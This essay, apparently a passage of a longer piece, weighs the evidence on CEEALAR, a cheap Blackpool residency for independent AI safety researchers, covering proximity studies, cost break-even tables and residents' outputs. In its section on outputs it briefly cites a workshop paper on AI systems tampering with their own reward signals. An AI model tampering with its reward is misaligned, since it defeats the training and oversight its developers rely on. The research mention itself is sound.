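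CEEALAR asked readers of the appeal whether it should put more effort into structured programmes or open-ended stays. One commenter, SecularSquirrel, thought that the field already had plenty of fellowships and that structure would undermine CEEALAR's main value, its freedom from pressure to perform for funders. SecularSquirrel wanted CEEALAR to keep costs low and take as many people as possible, even if some of them slacked off. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, had no objection to occasional programmes, but thought that replacing open stays with them would lose much of what the hotel had added. Cooper accepted that CEEALAR might have to offer whatever funders would support.

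The director's friend thought the value of a programme depended on how well a resident could direct their own work. People already working full-time on a project would gain little, while those changing careers, especially younger ones, could gain more. Funders would also have a clearer idea of what they were funding. CEEALAR agreed on both points. It promised to keep open stays, but said that some residents drift with too little structure.

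Other commenters disagreed about whether the field needed another fellowship. Chris Leong thought CEEALAR would learn more by trying a structured programme, but didn't want an imitation of MATS, a competitive programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Peter Barnett welcomed imitations because they give people MATS turns down a chance to show they can do valuable work. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, agreed and offered resources and accreditation for a version in Blackpool.

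CEEALAR houses about 20 people, so a fellowship of 10 to 15 would fill half to three-quarters of the places for three months. This would make it harder for a theorist who wanted to work undisturbed to get in. But fellows would be sure of three months from the start, while ordinary residents have to apply to stay beyond six weeks.

There is no public sign that the fellowship has run, possibly because CEEALAR is short of money. In April 2026, CEEALAR's application page offered only ordinary residencies and stays for paying guests, with optional community activities. Staff were trying to have residents arrive in groups so they could collaborate more. The charity was due to host *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026*, a four-day event in September for volunteers improving a website of AI safety resources. Such events bring people from the field to Blackpool for only a few days, so a researcher who needs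 regular expert supervision should arrange it before moving there.

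## What the evidence says where the two sides part

Advocates and critics of cheap places disagree about how much distance harms research, whether several cheap researchers are worth one expensive researcher, and how much CEEALAR's residents have achieved. They also disagree about whether saving money still matters, now that funders expect to have far more.

### Distance and feedback

No study appears to have measured how much feedback independent AI safety researchers lose by living far from a hub. The closest evidence comes from office workers and academic scientists. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) followed software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues there have to review important code before it goes live, so the economists could count the comments each engineer received.

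Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers on the teams that sat together received 23.9% more comments. That gap could reflect other differences between the teams, but most of it disappeared when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked remotely. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared, 18.3% or about one and a half comments per program, to sitting near teammates. A disproportionate share of the lost comments were helpful.

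New and young engineers lost the most feedback, which supports the critics' worry about beginners. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near colleagues, because helping others takes time. A newcomer in a hub may therefore get more mentoring, but senior researchers may get less of their own work done.

Working ten minutes' walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as working several states away. If research is similar, living in the same city as other researchers isn't enough to get more feedback from them. Someone who works alone in London would lose little feedback by moving to Blackpool, while someone who shares an office with people working on the same problem would lose more. The study also found that when a distant colleague joined a team, the members who still sat together gave each other less feedback, apparently because the team moved its meetings online. If one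 member of a small research group moves somewhere cheap, those who stay may therefore give each other less feedback too.

The engineers had a shared manager, a shared codebase and a duty to review each other's work. Independent researchers usually have none of these. CEEALAR's residents work close together but on separate projects, so they may gain less from proximity than the engineers did.

Reviewing code is also different from deciding what to research. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), Lin, Frey and Wu examined 20 million scientific papers published between 1960 and 2020 to see whether teams spread across several cities produced fewer "disruptive" papers than teams in one city. A paper is disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on. Scores range from −1 to 1, and any paper above zero counts as disruptive. The 1953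 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96.

Lin and colleagues found that 28% of papers were disruptive when all the authors worked in the same city, compared with 22% when they worked more than 600 kilometres apart. After adjusting for who the authors were and for differences between the papers, such as field, date and team size, the figures were much closer, at 20.4% and 19.5% respectively. Papers by distant collaborators received more citations on average in their first five years.

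The same study is less encouraging for newcomers. In nearly 90,000 papers that stated who did what, a scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time when working with people in the same city, but the same scientist did so 51% of the time when collaborating remotely. In remote teams, two authors with equal citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had about ten thousand times as many citations. Teams in one city showed no such decline. A beginner who works with a distant senior researcher may therefore spend more time carrying out someone else's idea and get less practice choosing problems.

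These results apply to people who already have collaborators, so they don't show whether someone working alone does better in a hub than in a cheap town. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which solo researchers and small teams were more likely to produce disruptive work, which fits Wentworth's hope that independent researchers will try new approaches. The data on feedback and collaboration in both studies end in 2020, before researchers could ask a capable AI model to criticise a draft.

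Distance probably reduces feedback, but how much depends mainly on whom the researcher would otherwise sit beside. The engineers still received most of their comments when they worked apart, and an independent researcher with no colleagues has fewer comments to lose.

### Ten residents or one employee

In early 2019, when the EA Hotel was running out of money, someone who had booked a stay there offered $100 for the best argument against donating to it. The post, *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, included a rough calculation. A resident cost about £6,000 a year. If an employee at an EA organisation cost £60,000, a donor could pay for one employee or ten residents.

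Suppose each resident has a probability *p* of being as good as the employee, and that those who aren't as good achieve nothing. Ten residents then do as much, on average, as 10*p* employees, so they are the better choice if *p* is more than 10%. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of a resident divided by the cost of the alternative.

The post's £60,000 figure is admittedly made up, and the answer changes a lot with the costs. CEEALAR's plans for 2026 imply about £13,500 per resident. The employee could also be the wrong comparison for a funder choosing between two independent researchers. In an appeal on Manifund, CEEALAR put its cost at just under $1,000 per person per month with 20 residents, against an average of $5,500 for an independent researcher on a grant.

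| Comparison | Cost of the alternative | Cost of a resident | Residents for the same money | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 post | £60,000 a year | £6,000 a year | 10 | 10% |
| The same employee, with CEEALAR's planned 2026 costs | £60,000 a year | £13,500 a year | 4.4 | 22.5% |
| An independent researcher on a grant | $5,500 a month | $1,000 a month | 5.5 | 18% |

The second row is probably too pessimistic, because an employee would also cost more in 2026 than in 2019. Even so, residents now have to be considerably better than the original calculation required.

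The result also depends on what the less successful residents do. If each of them achieves 5% as much as the employee, the break-even probability in the 2019 example falls from 10% to about 5%. If each does harm equal to 5% of the employee's value, it rises to about 14%. According to the post, serious harm is unlikely because people living with others in the movement would hear about risks they had missed. A very able person working alone seems more dangerous, on this view, than a less able one surrounded by advisers. One commenter doubted this because people often ignore criticism when they have already put work into a project or want to save face.

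Peter McCluskey's comment won the prize with 33 votes, and the two comments tied for second place had 21 each. McCluskey would rather fund one well-vetted researcher than ten people chosen at random. As a start-up investor, McCluskey had done badly by backing anyone with a good idea, and looking for unusually competent founders seemed better. McCluskey also expected early-stage charities in the top 5% to be worth more than ten times the average one. If researchers vary as much, and vetting reliably finds someone in the top 5%, that person is worth more than ten people chosen at random.

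The hotel didn't choose people at random, but McCluskey suspected that it mainly attracted those who weren't good enough for a top EA organisation. The post's author had already partly answered this by arguing that EA organisations were turning down many competent applicants, so a rejection was weak evidence that someone lacked ability. The hotel's organisers were also designing a scale from −5 to +5 for rating projects, on which +1 meant as valuable as giving the money directly to poor people. Residents who scored below +1 would have three months to improve or change their plans.

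McCluskey's own giving shows that careful vetting doesn't require looking for credentials. McCluskey began supporting Aubrey de Grey's longevity research in 2003, when de Grey had little to show except a good speech and a similar paper. The hotel's staff had longer to watch each resident, but we can't tell from a high vote count on a post that asked for criticism whether they were good judges of research.

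Aaron Gertler, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked why a donor with $10,000 shouldn't directly fund the hotel guest with the best project. The organisers replied that somebody had to bring the residents together before donors could choose among them. They compared a donation to the hotel with an investment in a venture capital fund, which saves investors the work of choosing individual start-ups. This is a good answer for small donors with little time, but it is less convincing for a large funder that employs its own assessors.

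Another commenter, Brendon, thought the hotel might be unnecessary. Residents could live with their parents, find cheap rooms elsewhere or take part-time jobs, and Brendon had heard of someone renting a room in Berkeley for $500 a month. Thirteen weeks of work at $15 an hour would roughly cover a year at the hotel, although this ignores tax and living costs during those weeks. The organisers said they were willing to fund people elsewhere if the cost was similar, but nobody had asked. They also valued the company residents got from living together.

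Brendon's comment points to a gap in the original calculation. Of the 20 guests the hotel interviewed, 15 had been doing the same work before they arrived, part-time or on their savings. A donor who houses such a person pays only for the extra work they do there. The hotel's residents reported being 2.2 times as productive there, which means they would have done about 45% as much elsewhere. If that were true of all ten residents, the break-even probability in the 2019 example would rise from 10% to about 18%. However, the calculation also leaves out any useful work the employee might have done elsewhere.

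### What residents have achieved

The figure of 2.2 comes from a survey that the EA Hotel cited in its November 2019 pitch to donors. In 2025, CEEALAR similarly reported that its 66 grantees so far that year were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been, or just over twice as productive. The number of grantees had risen by 36% from the year before.

An average can hide large differences between residents. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher mentioned in the 2019 pitch, had lost motivation while working alone in Sweden and thought she would have continued at about 30% of the pace she reached at the hotel. By her estimate, she was about 3.3 times as productive at the hotel. Max Carpendale, who studied invertebrate sentience, didn't think he was any more productive there, though he valued the hotel for other reasons. The average for the two is about 2.2 times.

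The hotel also published lists of what residents had produced. By October 2020, CEEALAR (2020), in *CEEALAR Fundraiser 9*, counted about 11,800 days of residence, equal to 32 years of one person's time. It listed:

- 102 posts on the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum
- five published papers and two preprints
- five jobs and three internships at EA organisations
- two PhD places.

That is about three posts per year of residence, which would be low for full-time researchers. But many residents were studying, applying for jobs or organising events, and some were working on things they hadn't yet published.

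The list also estimates how likely each result would have been without the hotel. Justin Shovelain wrote or directed 19 forum posts, each with an 80% chance of appearing anyway, so the expected number due to the hotel is only about four. Michele Campolo's AI safety posts mostly had a 25% chance. In the previous year's list, the EA Hotel estimated only a 15% chance that Davide Zagami would have co-authored a workshop paper on AI systems that tamper with their own reward signals without the hotel. The hotel therefore seems to have made more difference to some newcomers than to people who already belonged to a research group. These percentages don't account for the possibility, noted in the 2019 list, that residents might have done something equally valuable instead.

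The most important successes may be organisations. CEEALAR's strongest example is ML4Good, which runs machine learning bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety. The organisers of its British branch met at CEEALAR, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an independent organisation. By late 2025, ML4Good had an 18-month grant to run 18 camps. Linsefors went on to organise AI safety events, and said that AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, probably wouldn't have existed without the hotel. According to CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023*, the research group Orthogonal also launched while staying at the hotel.

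Under hits-based giving, one organisation like ML4Good could justify funding many stays that produced nothing useful. Its founders met in Blackpool, but they might otherwise have met at a conference or on a course, and donors can't tell how likely that was from their meeting alone.

The productivity figures have the same weakness. Residents have to guess how much they would have done somewhere else. They may feel grateful for free housing, and they know the charity needs good results to raise money. They also chose to move there, so the place probably suits them. Even if every answer is honest, the survey can't separate the effect of CEEALAR from the effect of having more free time, because someone who leaves a part-time job to do research will get more research done almost anywhere.

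A comparison group would help. Brendon suggested following applicants the hotel turned down. CEEALAR could compare those who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one, or choose by lottery among similar applicants when it has too few rooms. Checking two years later who was doing useful research would then give donors much better evidence than surveys do.

In a 2023 survey of former CEEALAR residents, 80% of those who replied were working in EA, most of them on AI safety. The charity's summary doesn't give the response rate, and people who have left EA are less likely to answer. If 40% had replied and none of the others worked in EA, the share among everyone surveyed would be 32%. CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* page names many former residents, but being listed is optional and some entries describe only what people did during their stay.

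In its annual report for 2023–24, CEEALAR set a target of 50% of grantees going on to careers focused on public benefit, but it didn't report how many had done so. In November 2025 the charity was still planning a system to contact former residents 6, 12 and 24 months after they left.

There is slightly more evidence about LTFF grants. In 2021 an outside evaluator looked up the recipients of 23 grants from late 2018 and early 2019. Eleven grants had done as well as expected or better and six had disappointed, but the evaluator found very little information about the other six. Most individuals with a research direction had visibly done well, and people with experience in the kind of work they proposed had done better than those without it. This supports McCluskey's preference for vetting. But the evaluator relied mainly on brief internet searches, had no comparison group and didn't consider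 where people lived. Only one of the grants was for study, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence about career changers.

### Whether money is still scarce

The argument for cheap places is stronger when money is short, but in 2026 many funders expect it to be plentiful. Lundin, announcing the Transformative AI Fund for EA Funds, cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that people made rich by AI could give an extra $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Ransohoff expected much of the early spending to be aimed at making the transition to advanced AI go well. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh likewise described funders looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

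If they are right, the field will be short of places to spend the money, which is why Lundin wants to fund new organisations. Parikh put more weight on noticing important ideas that others had overlooked, and didn't think more hours from grant assessors would solve the problem. A funder with billions to spend gains little by saving a few thousand pounds on one person's rent. It might sensibly pay London prices if that made a good researcher even slightly more productive.

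But Ransohoff's figure is an estimate of what people may intend to give, not money that charities already have, and the Transformative AI Fund started with only about $1M. Its backers also make an argument much like the original case for the EA Hotel. Lundin wrote that more people would try to found organisations if trying cost them less, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. A free room can lower that cost too. CEEALAR could therefore present itself to funders as a place where founders meet and test their ideas, with ML4Good as its best evidence.

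CEEALAR might also save large funders some administrative work. Grants to individuals were legally awkward for the LTFF's host charity, while a single grant to CEEALAR can support about 20 people. One commenter on *Celebrating 2023* argued that grantmakers who lack the staff to assess many small applications could delegate that work to CEEALAR. They would still have to trust its judgement about whom to admit.

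In late 2025 CEEALAR was still struggling to raise a budget that is tiny beside the sums funders are discussing, so a general lack of money in the field can't fully explain the difficulty. Some funders may not have looked closely, and others may have decided they had better options. They don't always explain their reasons in public. In 2019 a reader of the hotel's list of results held back from commenting because criticism felt antisocial when some residents might lose their home. Another replied that critics might have nothing new to add, because donors could look at the results and decide for themselves.

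Individual applicants can also be short of money while the field as a whole has plenty. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project grants. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in 13, although the project had £27M available. The applications came from 466 institutions, so most applicants probably weren't independent researchers. AISI also judged proposals on quality and feasibility, so more money wouldn't necessarily have changed its decisions.

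A researcher whom several funders have turned down may only be able to keep working full-time by renting a cheap room. The funders may have missed a good idea, or the idea may need work. Before moving, the researcher should try to find out which, by asking the funders for their reasons or showing the proposal to someone who knows the subject.
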